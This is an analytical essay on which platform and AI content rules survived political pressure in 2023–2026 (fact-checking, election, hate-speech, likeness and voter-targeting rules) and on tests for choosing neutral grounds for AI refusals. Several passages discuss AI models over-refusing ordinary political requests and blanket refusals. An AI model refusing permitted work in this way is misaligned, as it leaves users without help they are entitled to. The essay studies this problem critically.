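Meta spent eight years paying outside journalists to check claims on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. According to PolitiFact, one of those partners, Meta flagged posts to the checkers, who chose which claims to examine by their own editorial standards. If they rated a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people and notified those who had shared it. The policy therefore restricted posts for inaccuracy and relied on outsiders to judge it.

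On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in a post called "More speech, fewer mistakes" that the fact-checkers had biases that affected what they chose to check and how. He also wrote that one or two in every ten of Meta's content removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. That error rate is serious, and a good reason to remove fewer posts. But it covered removals under all of Meta's rules, not the fact-checkers' ratings, which mostly reduced a post's reach, so it is only a weak reason to end fact-checking.

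James Steyer, founder of Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, responded to the announcement by accusing Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of trying to "cozy up to political leaders" (Common Sense Media, 2025). Steyer offered no inside evidence of motive, but Zuckerberg himself cited the political environment after Donald Trump's victory in his video about the change (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025, *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*). The two journalists had a stake in the story because they worked for a partner that Meta had just dropped, but anyone can watch the video. When a reporter asked Trump that day whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump answered "Probably", though a politician has an obvious reason to take the credit.

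Meta's retreat had begun earlier, however. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* traces it to a 2020 decision that Republicans never forgave, when Facebook limited a story about Hunter Biden, son of then-candidate Joe Biden, while it waited for a fact-check. Zuckerberg told Jim Jordan's House committee in an August 2024 letter that the company would stop demoting posts that fact-checkers had not yet evaluated. Pitt Cyber's tracker also lists Meta lifting its remaining restrictions on Trump's accounts in July 2024. These steps show that Meta was moving in this direction before the election, though it could have been preparing for a possible Trump win.

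Meta ended the programme only in the United States, which counts against its explanation that the fact-checkers made biased choices, since bias would be as much of a problem in Brazil or France. Meta could reply that it wanted to try the replacement in one country first. By Zuckerberg's own account, politics clearly played some part, but that doesn't settle whether the fact-checkers had been fair.

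YouTube's case involves two separate events, which most coverage treated as one. The first was YouTube's decision to end its rules against false claims about COVID and the 2020 presidential election. It had begun removing false medical claims about COVID in May 2020, and claims that fraud had changed the election result that December. It dropped the election rule in June 2023, saying that removing such videos could curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. It retired its separate COVID rules by December 2024, according to Deseret News (2025). Biden was president on both dates, and his White House wanted more removals, whatever pressure Republicans in Congress were applying.

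The second event came on 23 September 2025, when lawyers for Alphabet, which owns YouTube, wrote to Jordan's committee. According to MLex's *Google to reinstate YouTube accounts banned over Covid, US election claims* (2025), YouTube would let creators return if it had terminated their channels for repeated violations of COVID and election rules "that are no longer in effect". CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reported that the letter answered subpoenas. The lawyers wrote that YouTube would support free expression "no matter the political atmosphere". Six days later YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his own channel.

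Political pressure is much easier to see in YouTube's offer to lift the bans than in its decision to end the rules. A committee with subpoena power had complained about these bans for years, and YouTube announced the offer in a letter to that committee. Tubefilter's *YouTube is fine with creators spreading misinformation, actually* (2025), from a trade publication about online video, calls it capitulation to the Trump administration. The company's defence is also reasonable, because a lifetime ban for breaking a rule is hard to justify once the rule no longer exists. A fair company might have offered to lift the bans without a subpoena, but YouTube could have done so in 2023 for the election cases and waited until a hostile committee was asking.

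The letter also said that senior Biden administration officials had pressed the company to remove COVID content, according to Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech* (2025). YouTube adopted both rules in 2020, when Trump was president, so the dates don't support accounts that suggest this pressure produced the rules. *YouTube will restore channels banned for COVID and election misinformation*, a news report, summarises Alphabet's version roughly that way, saying that COVID misinformation was not at first against the rules and that Biden officials then kept asking for removals. Biden's officials could have influenced how the company applied or extended the rules, but a letter written to satisfy Republican investigators is not neutral evidence of how much. The same record should therefore also cover rules that companies adopt or tighten,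 since a government of the left is more likely to influence those decisions.

When YouTube dropped its rule against false claims about the 2020 election result, it kept its rules against misleading people about when, where or how to vote. Both covered false statements about elections, and YouTube reviewed them at the same time. To enforce the rule it dropped, YouTube had to defend one answer to a question that divided the parties. A false polling date misleads voters of either party who rely on it, and election officials publish the correct date.

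### Rules that protect groups

Meta changed its hateful-conduct policy the day it ended fact-checking. The old text prohibited calling people mentally ill because of a protected characteristic. The new text made an exception for gender and sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. It also allowed users to argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and to make the same argument about gay people if they based it on religious belief.

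Kaplan explained the change by arguing that Meta's rules on immigration and gender had become stricter than public debate, and that people should be able to say on Facebook what a politician can say on television or in Congress. This is a strong argument against over-enforcement, because a rule that removes a lawmaker's speech about a pending bill interferes with politics. But the new rules went further than his argument required. Meta could have protected arguments about policy for every group and kept the ban on insults. Instead, it chose an exception that lets a user call gay people mentally ill because they are gay, but does not let the same user call Christians mentally ill because of their religion. Critics could accuse the old rule of favouring one side of a debate, and the revised rule gives a different result when the groups are swapped.

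Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, said in April 2025 that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. This bears on Meta's motive, because a company that had studied its own mistakes at length would normally be able to show that study. The subjects Meta singled out, immigration and gender, were also central to the campaign Trump had just won.

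In May 2025 Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the share of bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen only slightly. The first figure supports Meta's case for the reversal. The second is less informative because Meta counts only posts that break its current rules, which leaves out any insults it now permits. Comparing harm before and after a reversal requires applying the same rules, preferably the old ones, to posts from both periods.

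Anthropic kept its equivalent rule against promoting discrimination on the basis of protected attributes in the *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026. It removed a catch-all for "any other identifying trait" and added caste and disability to the list of attributes. It also narrowed a neighbouring clause. Under the 2024 text, customers could not "depict support" for organisations associated with violent extremism or hateful behaviour, which a novelist or satirist might well need to do. The current text instead prohibits providing "material support" to them. Nobody seems to have made a political issue of either edit.

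### Rules adopted as a precaution

Companies reversed other rules because they had written them broadly, before they knew how people would use their models, and later decided that the rules blocked too much. Anthropic's campaign ban was one of these rules. OpenAI loosened or removed three others between February and April 2025.

#### Contested topics

OpenAI published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* on 12 February 2025, about three weeks after Trump's inauguration. The company announced a commitment to "intellectual freedom" and wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", though it made an exception for answers that would seriously hurt someone. It wanted its models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without any agenda. The revised spec's "Stay in bounds" chapter listed every reason for which OpenAI intended its models to refuse.

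The news article *OpenAI tries to 'uncensor' ChatGPT* offered two explanations for the change: an effort to win the new administration's favor, and a wider shift in how Silicon Valley thinks about AI safety. The earlier wording makes the second explanation more plausible than the timing suggests. OpenAI had already told models in the first Model Spec, from May 2024, to take an objective point of view by default and not to try to change anyone's mind. The 2025 version made those ideas more prominent and gave them a name that appealed to conservatives. OpenAI said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people and feedback on the first version had informed parts of the 2025 version, though it admitted that the studies did not yet represent broad public views.

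OpenAI reported that its models followed the new text much better than its best system of the previous May. It attributed most of the gain to better training and some of it to the policy change. That score combines both effects, so it can't show how many political questions the old policy wrongly blocked. To prove over-refusal, a developer should run the same prompts on the same model under both sets of rules.

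#### Images of public figures

When OpenAI released image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it dropped DALL·E's blanket ban on depicting adult public figures and let them opt out instead. Joanne Jang, who then led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing specific real-world harms. She added that OpenAI did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve special protection.

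A commercial motive for the change is more plausible than political appeasement, because a popular new product that refused to draw celebrities would have annoyed many customers. Jordan had sent his letters about AI censorship to OpenAI and others that same month, but a politician gains little from a tool that lets anyone draw him, and users most want to caricature the people in power.

Critics fairly objected that an opt-out puts the burden on the person depicted, who has to learn that the tool exists and then act, while the old block protected people who did nothing. Still, the opt-out at least let people say what they wanted, and OpenAI later went further in that direction with the likeness clause in its usage policies. The company thus moved from a rule about who appears in an image to one about permission and deception.

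#### Persuasion

The third change was to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for testing new models for dangerous abilities before release, and did not alter any refusals. In the first version, published in beta in December 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. In 2024, the company rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium" for persuasion, the model's highest score of the four.

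Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, announced on 15 April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion as a tracked risk. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, and said it would address the problem through the Model Spec, its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for laws in Florida and California on labelling AI content.

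The best argument against the decision is that OpenAI did not even move persuasion to its "research categories", the list of risks it does not yet understand well enough to track. A model that shifted a national election by two points might kill nobody and would be hard to measure, so a definition of harm based on deaths and dollars would leave it out, yet most people would call it serious. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, interpreted the move more neutrally in Fortune (2025), as leaving persuasion to society and regulators or folding it into OpenAI's other rules.

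The evidence that political pressure caused the change is thin. OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological risks in the same revision, and no party was lobbying for that. Republicans complained about models that refused requests or took sides, and testing a model before release doesn't make it refuse anything. However, the company lost a regular measurement that would have helped it defend its remaining rules. A series of test results going back to 2023 would be useful to a developer asked for evidence that targeted political manipulation is dangerous.

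#### Voter targeting

Anthropic made the main reversal of 2026. Its 2025 policy still banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared that policy with the latest version, the fifth in its history, and found that the clause is gone. A campaign may now use data it lawfully holds to have Claude write one letter for retired nurses and another for young farmers, provided the letters identify their sender honestly and make honest claims.

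Anthropic announced the new policy on 8 October, less than four weeks before the midterm elections, but it took effect on 12 November, nine days after the vote. No campaign could have used the new permission in that election, which is why the record needs both dates.

In the same revision, Anthropic strengthened its rules on deception. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company combined its scattered rules on such conduct into one section that covers both political and commercial deception. This is the only change in the record for which a company cited misuse it had observed itself.

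Six days later, Anthropic published usage figures in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% (about five conversations in a sample of that size) broke the company's election rules. This suggests that ordinary users seldom ask for prohibited election content, which makes broad precautionary bans harder to defend. The figure is weak evidence about the damage done by the few who do, since one operator with a good script can run hundreds of fake accounts. It also doesn't cover businesses that reach Claude through their own software, where large-scale targeting would more likely happen.

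OpenAI kept more of its precautions over the same period. It still bans campaign messaging at scale, and its October 2025 Model Spec included a root rule against manipulating the political views of specific groups. Two American companies under the same government chose different policies on targeting, so the political climate can't fully explain their decisions.

### Rules that stayed

No major developer or platform in this record relaxed its rule against sexual images of real people made without their consent. Meta kept its ban through the January 2025 changes, and that June it sued a company that advertised an app for making fake nudes. Anthropic's 2024 policy banned sexually explicit content in general without naming such images, while its 2026 policy names them and also covers threats to share them and tools for making them. xAI came under heavy pressure to tighten Grok's image rules,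 which were looser than its rivals'.

Politicians supported this rule. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. The rule has therefore not had to withstand a hostile government. Its survival shows that the reason for it has valuable support across parties, but does not prove that a developer would keep the rule if a president attacked it.

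Rules against impersonation also lasted. Anthropic's 2024 text barred impersonating real entities to mislead people, and the current text covers fake candidates, officials, campaigns and news outlets. It also exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", which makes it clearer what the rule permits. The wording of the company's ban on bullying and harassing individuals has barely changed since 2024.

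In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused a direct demand to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The demand, the refusal and the penalty are all on the record, which isn't true of any of the reversals. Anthropic's current policy still prohibits tracking people without their consent and developing or operating software for weapons targeting, but it allows the company to negotiate different terms with government customers.

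These restrictions have nothing to do with deepfakes or elections, and they rest on values that the Pentagon plainly did not share. They survived because Anthropic was willing to lose the business. A developer with less money or conviction might have dropped the same rules, based on the same values, within a week. A few months later, GSA withdrew its draft clause against discretionary refusals. Governments reverse themselves too, so a company that waits may find that the demand has been dropped.

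### Which grounds gave way

The table sorts the rules by the reason each company relied on. Some rules had more than one reason, and the classification is a matter of judgment.

| Ground of the rule | Gave way | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on disputed public questions | Meta's US fact-checking (2025); YouTube's rules on the 2020 election (2023) and COVID (2024) | Anthropic's ban on false political and health claims |
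| Accuracy about how to vote | None | YouTube's and Anthropic's rules on voting procedures |
| Protection of groups | Meta's rules on gender, sexual orientation and immigration (2025) | Anthropic's rule on protected attributes |
| Precaution about political influence | Anthropic's bans on campaigning (2025) and voter targeting (2026); OpenAI's tracking of persuasion (2025) | OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging |
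| Avoiding sensitive topics or people | OpenAI's limits on contested topics and on images of public figures (2025) | None |
| Deception about who is speaking | None | Anthropic's rules on impersonation and fake accounts, tightened in 2026 |
| Consent to sexual images | None | Meta's and Anthropic's rules, the latter explicit by 2026 |
| Limits on state surveillance and weapons | None | Anthropic's restrictions, despite the Pentagon's penalty (2026) |

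The rules that stayed in place without dispute mostly protect someone identifiable: the woman in the fake nude, the candidate whose voice a stranger has copied, or the voter given the wrong polling date. Each of them would object whatever their politics. Most of the rules that were reversed required the company to settle a public argument or to guard against a harm it had not yet measured.

Anthropic's ban on false political claims complicates this pattern. It covers false or misleading information about candidates, parties and policies, which makes it at least as broad as anything YouTube abandoned, yet it has lasted, possibly because few people have noticed it. When YouTube deleted a popular channel, the owner and a million subscribers knew the same day and could complain to Congress. A company that seldom enforces a contract clause in public doesn't provoke such complaints. If so, the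 rule is untested, and it could become a problem the first time Anthropic suspends a well-known campaign for a false claim about a tax bill.

The sample is also small and far from random. It contains about ten loosened rules at four American companies, included because journalists and politicians paid attention to them. Rules that companies quietly kept or dropped attract less coverage. Open Terms Archive logged two tightened rules in the autumn of 2025, when Pinterest widened its definition of prohibited political advertising and the streaming site Kick restricted political activity, but neither became a national story. The companies also watch one another, so when several make similar decisions in one year, some may be copying the first.

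Ten cases like these can disprove a sweeping claim. For example, Anthropic's rule on protected attributes refutes the idea that no company can keep a group-protection rule under a hostile government. The cases can also suggest which grounds are worth trying first, but they can't support a rate such as "rules based on accuracy fail two times in three", because reclassifying a single rule would change the fraction.

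A better study would start from the rules themselves rather than from news coverage. A researcher could collect every clause on elections, harassment and synthetic media that a dozen companies had in force on 1 November 2024. Two people would classify each clause by its justification without knowing what happened to it, and the researcher would then check which clauses survived. Repeating the study with the rules in force in the last month before a Democratic president takes office would show whether the same justifications hold up when the pressure comes from the left.

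## Choose the reason on which each rule rests

A developer might ban realistic fake videos of politicians because the politician did not agree to appear, because viewers would believe the video, because the words in it are false, or because the company would rather not make such videos. Each reason supports the same rule, but each sets a different boundary for it and gives opponents something different to attack. Past reversals are too few to show which reason to choose, so a developer also has to test each one against requests that users might make.

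### Four tests

To run the party-swap test, a reviewer rewrites a case with the parties exchanged and checks that the rule gives the same result. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a small version, in which a user asks the model to score a proof by a student named Mike, then the identical proof by a student named Maria, and the scores must match. Political cases take more care because the reviewer has to change the slogans and policies along with the names, while keeping the task and the truth of the claim fixed. For example, a reviewer might pair the false story that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election with the false story that Russian hackers changed the vote totals in 2016. Reviewers should also swap the person asking, since a model whose memory includes users' politics could respond differently to the same request from two people.

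In the opponent test, the developer gives the written rule and a set of cases to someone who dislikes its politics but will follow the text honestly, then checks whether that person reaches the same results as its own staff. A rule can pass this test and fail the party swap, or the reverse. Every reviewer would apply "Never depict the incumbent" the same way, but the result reverses when the candidates trade places. "Decline anything that endangers democracy" names no party, and a single reviewer could apply it quite consistently, but a Republican and a Democrat would decline different things.

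The capture test applies to rules that rely on outside authorities. If a rule requires the model to accept whatever a court, ministry or election commission decides, a government that controls that body also controls the rule. A rule can still rely on some public records. Thousands of local offices, newspapers and party volunteers know the date of a US election, so no official can quietly change it. A national inflation figure is easier to manipulate because it usually comes from one office.

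A model that refused nothing would do well on all of this, so the coverage test checks whether a ground still covers serious harms. A reasonable list of these harms has five items: a fake sexual image of a real person, a cloned voice announcing that a candidate has quit, a false polling date sent to voters, a campaign of threats against an election worker, and propaganda calling for violence against an ethnic or religious group. The policy as a whole has to cover all five, but no single ground has to.

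### Seven grounds

#### Legality

A rule of refusing only what the law forbids lets the developer tell an angry user that the decision wasn't based on its own opinion, because elected legislators wrote the law and judges interpret it. Such a rule is also the hardest to call "discretionary", the word GSA used in the draft clause it later withdrew.

But a hostile government controls the law, as Turkey's ban on insulting the president shows. In the United States, by contrast, a policy based on legality alone would allow most false political statements and most hateful speech.

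Disclosure partly addresses the worry about control. Under the Model Spec, if local law forces the model to leave out something that OpenAI's own rules would allow, the model must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. The user then knows who is responsible for the omission but still doesn't get the information, and a developer who finds a law intolerable still has to fight it in court or leave the market.

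#### Harm to a person who has not consented

A rule based on consent leaves the decision to the person affected. If a candidate agrees to appear in a synthetic video, her agreement removes the objection to it, and nobody at the company has to form a view of her politics.

Much of politics, however, consists of things people don't consent to. No senator agrees to a hostile cartoon or a leaflet listing her worst votes. A broad consent rule would let every official veto criticism, and a government press office could refuse permission for the whole cabinet at once.

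A consent rule can avoid this problem by covering only things over which a person plainly has a claim, such as her naked body, her home address, and a likeness realistic enough for people to believe. OpenAI limits its likeness clause in this way. With a closed list, reviewers of different politics should agree on most cases. They won't agree on a rule that bans only "harm", because people of every party consider some opposing speech harmful. Even a well-drafted consent rule misses propaganda that names nobody, and it is an awkward fit for a false polling date, which can mislead anyone who reads it.

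#### Fraud or impersonation

People with opposing politics all object when someone else imitates their candidate's voice. A developer can enforce a rule against this by checking whether the apparent speaker is the real one, without judging whether the message is true.

The request a model receives seldom reveals whether someone will use the output to deceive, because a film scene and a scam script can contain the same words. OpenAI handles spam and scams mainly outside the model because they depend on what people do with the content afterwards. A developer can still base the rule on features visible in the request: a real person named as the speaker, a realistic format, the lack of a label, and an instruction to remove a watermark. Account monitoring has to catch deception that can't be identified from the request.

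Rules against deception also tend to expand in scope. Once "deceptive" covers any misleading argument, the developer again has to judge what is true. A clearly labelled fake nude deceives nobody, so a policy based only on preventing fraud would allow it.

#### Factual accuracy

False information hurts anyone who relies on it, whatever their party, and the White House demands accuracy from the models that agencies buy. But somebody has to decide what is accurate. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that information quality may differ between political viewpoints, in which case a model would have to include worse information to look balanced.

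If official bodies make the decision, politicians may try to take control of those bodies. Argentina's left-leaning government took control of the national statistics institute in 2007, and for years economists distrusted its inflation figures. In August 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

It helps to separate what a model asserts from what it will help a user argue. OpenAI wants evidence-based answers to factual questions, but its Model Spec also approves an answer that argues, at the user's request, that Stalin was a good leader and includes a reminder that his regime killed millions. Accuracy affects what that answer includes, but it isn't a reason to refuse the request. Accuracy works best as a reason for refusal when it concerns facts that every party already takes from the same public records, such as polling dates and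 registration deadlines.

#### Protection of groups

The best argument for a separate ground is that the others can fail to cover a pamphlet demanding the expulsion of a religious minority. Such a pamphlet may name no one, impersonate no one, contain no checkable claim and be legal in the United States.

Critics answer that any list of protected groups is a political decision. Under the Model Spec, the model won't put "no white people" in a roommate advertisement but will put "no parents" in the same advertisement, because parents are not on OpenAI's list. US fair-housing law, however, protects families with children. Reviewers' politics also affect what they consider "hateful". A reviewer who thinks opposition to immigration is hateful and another who thinks affirmative action is hateful will each refuse essays that the other would write.

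Both problems shrink if the rule protects everyone who has a given trait (white people as well as black people, Christians as well as Muslims) and names acts, such as slurs and calls for internment, instead of attitudes. People can still dispute the choice of traits. A developer could avoid that by copying the list from an anti-discrimination statute, but then the legislature could change the rule by amending the statute.

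#### Protection of democratic processes

Elections let people remove a government, and a voter who misses one because she was given a false polling date cannot get her vote back. These facts justify extra care around elections, including against harms that have no single victim.

Opponents are also most likely to disagree about what protects democracy, because in many countries each side thinks the other is the threat to it. Suppose a user wants an essay arguing that postal voting invites fraud. One reviewer declines because the essay could reduce trust in elections, while another thinks blocking it is undemocratic. A ruling party could also claim that any unwelcome report on how it ran the vote could reduce trust in elections.

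Naming the prohibited acts removes most of the disagreement. Anthropic lists deceptive campaigns, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about voting processes, and people of any party could apply those in much the same way. It also lists creating "fake digital content to influence political discourse". Read literally, that could cover an obvious parody, though Anthropic's full policy exempts clearly disclosed parody.

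#### The developer's own product or editorial choice

A company may simply say that it doesn't want to make something. One of the three aims behind OpenAI's Model Spec is to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. A company that gives this kind of reason is being candid and doesn't have to explain how the content would cause harm. In the United States, it can also argue that the First Amendment protects its choice.

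On the other hand, saying that the company was free to choose the rule gives the person refused no reason to accept the result, and it would justify refusing one party as easily as refusing both. It also leaves the company with no principled answer when an official asks it to choose a different rule.

Product limits that apply to everyone avoid some of these problems. A company that doesn't offer voice cloning to anyone treats all parties alike, and anyone can check this. But such a limit also prevents many harmless projects.

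The table gives the results. They are judgments, and a developer should repeat the exercise with real reviewers and its own wording.

| Ground | Party-swap test | Opponent test | Capture test | Serious harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Passes unless the law protects one side | Mostly passes | Fails | Varies by country |
| Harm without consent | Passes | Passes with a closed list of harms | Passes | Sexual fakes, cloned voices, threats |
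| Fraud or impersonation | Passes | Passes if limited to who is speaking | Passes | Cloned voices; false polling dates sent in an official's name |
| Factual accuracy | Passes if neither side picked the facts | Passes on voting procedure, fails on disputed questions | Passes only with several independent records | False polling dates, fake withdrawals |
| Protection of groups | Passes if it covers everyone with the trait | Passes for named acts, fails for "hateful" | Passes unless the list follows a statute | Propaganda against groups |
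| Democratic processes | Passes if the rule names no side | Fails unless the rule names acts | Fails if an official body decides | False polling dates, fake withdrawals, threats to election workers |
| Product or editorial choice | Passes for flat limits only | Passes for flat limits only | Fails | Whatever the developer includes |

Consent and fraud are the best reasons for a rule, and together they cover the sexual image, the cloned voice and the threats. A narrow accuracy rule about voting procedure covers the false polling date, and a narrow group rule covers the propaganda. A developer can therefore address all five harms without ruling on disputed public questions or making a general appeal to democracy.

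### One request under seven grounds

Ruth Alder, a fictional senator, is running for re-election. She voted for a trade bill, and a factory in her state later closed. A volunteer for her opponent asks for a realistic video in which she says she is glad it closed, though she never said this. He plans to post it with the word "PARODY" on screen throughout. The table also covers the same video without the label, and an unlabelled video in which a synthetic Alder reads aloud a sentence she really wrote in a newsletter.

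| Ground | Labelled parody | Same video, no label | Her real words, synthetic video, no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
| Harm without consent | Answer, if the rule covers only believable likenesses; otherwise decline | Decline | Decline |
| Fraud or impersonation | Answer | Decline | Decline |
| Factual accuracy | Decline, unless the rule exempts satire | Decline | Answer |
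| Protection of groups | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Democratic processes | Reviewers split | Decline | Reviewers split |
| Product or editorial choice | Whatever the developer decided | Whatever the developer decided | Whatever the developer decided |

Fraud and accuracy lead to opposite results in two of the three cases, although people often group them under the word "misinformation". The parody is false but fools nobody. The newsletter video is accurate, yet viewers would wrongly believe that Alder had recorded it. If a developer justified its rule on both grounds, the model would have to guess which one to apply, and a critic could choose whichever ground made the guess look partisan. It is safer to give each rule one primary ground and to mention a second only where it leads to the same result.

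If the volunteer asked instead for an unlabelled clip of Alder announcing that she had left the race, the model would decline whether its rule rested on consent, fraud, accuracy or democratic processes. The choice of reason makes little difference to the worst requests, but it matters a great deal for satire and hard-hitting political attacks, which are the cases an opponent is likely to collect.

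### How developers justify their rules now

OpenAI attaches a short reason to each group of rules in its current usage policies. It bans threats and harassment because "everyone has a right to safety and security". It puts the clause on likenesses under privacy, which makes it a consent rule. The rules on impersonation, political campaigning and election interference share the reason that people "should be able to make decisions about their lives and their communities". That reason supports the impersonation rule, since a voter who has been fooled about who is speaking hasn't really made the decision. It supports the campaigning ban less well, because an honest leaflet leaves its readers free to decide, however many copies a campaign prints. To justify that ban, OpenAI has to rely on its separate argument about giving society time to adapt.

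OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* focuses on election images that people might mistake for documentary evidence, and the company wants to leave room for illustration and social commentary. The reason behind this rule is preventing fraud. The bans on election interference and discouraging people from voting also apply to cartoons, which makes sense because a cartoon can give a wrong polling date as easily as a photograph can.

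OpenAI gives a different basis for its root rule against targeted political manipulation. Its October 2025 Model Spec cites the "integrity of civic conversations" and caution as models become more persuasive. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about the candidate he favours. He has plainly consented, but the model offers only neutral information and general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get round the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI puts the protection of political debate ahead of consent and gives a practical reason that people of any party can assess.

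The company also grants some partners exceptions to its usage policies, case by case and sometimes under written terms. The party-swap test should cover these too, because a rule that treats everyone alike stops doing so if one side's allies get the exceptions.

Anthropic says its usage policy is meant to prevent "real-world harm", a phrase so broad that the specific rules have to supply most of the reasoning. The rules on elections rest mainly on preventing deception, and the rule on discrimination rests on protecting groups. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic instead states values, saying it wants Claude to be "honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". Anthropic's guidelines on particular subjects must never conflict with the constitution as a whole. Claude may therefore refuse something because of a published value rather than any of the seven grounds.

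Elon Musk's xAI, which now appears as SpaceXSI on its policy page, relies most heavily on the law. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, puts its deepfake rules under the instruction to comply with the law and treats violations as breaches of privacy or of the right of publicity (a person's right to control how others exploit their name and image). The rules cover sexualised images of real people, deceptive impersonation, and portrayals that are defamatory or show someone in a "false light". The policy has no separate rule on elections or hateful speech, though someone who sent out false polling dates might break the clause against "materially misrepresenting" information.

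SpaceXSI also bars content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction, with no exception for laws that shield rulers. Read literally, this would apply Turkey's insult law to users in Turkey. The policy's opening condition, that customers use the service "to be a good human", would fail the opponent test.

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy prohibits impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes when the user means to deceive. This rule rests on preventing fraud, a reason most people could apply. Google also allows exceptions for education and art, and wherever the public benefit outweighs the harm. Reviewers with different politics would measure that benefit differently.

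A published reason helps only if the person refused sees it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, only two gave users any justification when enforcing a rule. The count is old, but a user blocked by a filter today still can't know the reason unless the product displays it.

### Is neutrality possible at all?

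In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religions and moral outlooks could live under the same laws. He answered that citizens should settle basic political questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept without adopting their outlook. People of any faith could accept "you would turn up to vote on the wrong day" as a reason, but "my scripture forbids it" depends on sharing the speaker's religion. The opponent test is a rough working version of this idea.

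Rawls was writing about states, but Fisher and colleagues argue that his principles also apply to AI developers. He wanted the state to be neutral in its aims and thought neutrality of effect was impracticable, so by his standard a rule does not fail merely because it falls harder on one party. The weak point is the word "reasonable". Rawls deliberately left it vague, and whoever decides which outlooks count as reasonable excludes somebody in doing so.

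Fisher and colleagues give several reasons for thinking full neutrality is impossible. Anyone who values neutrality already values tolerance and civility, which some outlooks reject. The political centre is a position like any other. Doing nothing favours whichever side is stronger. Nobody can fully check whether a decision was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the motives behind it are hidden. Language models bring further problems, such as biased training data and biased human raters. They also produce answers partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a lopsided answer.

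They still think developers should try to approximate neutrality, which they treat as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Joseph Raz. They propose eight ways to do this, including refusing a question, presenting every reasonable view, and having many models with different leanings. They rate refusal as safe, clear and fair, but poor on usefulness and on the user's freedom to find information. They add that refusal is fair only if it applies to every side, because a model that refuses only one side becomes biased as a system, even if each refusal looks neutral on its own.

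The impossibility argument is much stronger against some rules than others. Opinions on tax fall along a spectrum, and a model that always recommended the middle would be taking a side. Opinions on whether a stranger may clone a candidate's voice to fool her supporters don't form a similar spectrum, so a rule against it can't favour the centre. The argument about doing nothing does apply to refusals, and OpenAI partly concedes this in the Model Spec by calling refusal to discuss a polarising subject "itself a form of agenda".

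A more radical objection concerns which rules exist at all. Consent and fraud, which did best in the tests, protect an individual's control over her body, voice and decisions. A devout believer might think mockery of the sacred far worse than a fake quotation, and a trade unionist might think the same of letters designed to frighten workers out of organising. Most policies have no specific rule about either, and swapping the parties in the existing rules would never expose the omission. A podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discussed a version of this worry, whether the values in Claude's constitution are "too Western and culturally specific".

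This objection is correct, and better drafting won't remove it. A developer can reduce the problem by asking people with very different outlooks which harms they would add, applying the four tests to each suggestion, and publishing its reasons for any rejections. A ban on blasphemy would probably fail the opponent test, because believers of different faiths would apply it to different things. A rule against threatening workers who organise might well pass. Even so, the tests favour rules that strangers can agree on, and a person who thinks the true religion should govern speech has no reason to prefer such rules.

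Others think developers should stop claiming to be neutral and say what they value. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a forum discussion of the spec's first version, one participant called OpenAI's habit of presenting both sides well-intentioned but crude. They wanted a model with "good moral and political epistemology", meaning one that reasons well about such questions and separates facts from values.

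Some critics also suspect that neutrality is a label for whatever the current government wants. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* makes this charge about the even-handedness that Anthropic promises in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The answers Anthropic rewards in training can include respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions", which The Decoder takes as a sign that the company is moving Claude into line with American political demands. One such phrase is weak evidence, but it would become strong evidence if a party swap showed that Anthropic rewarded no comparable respect for, say, movements for social reform.

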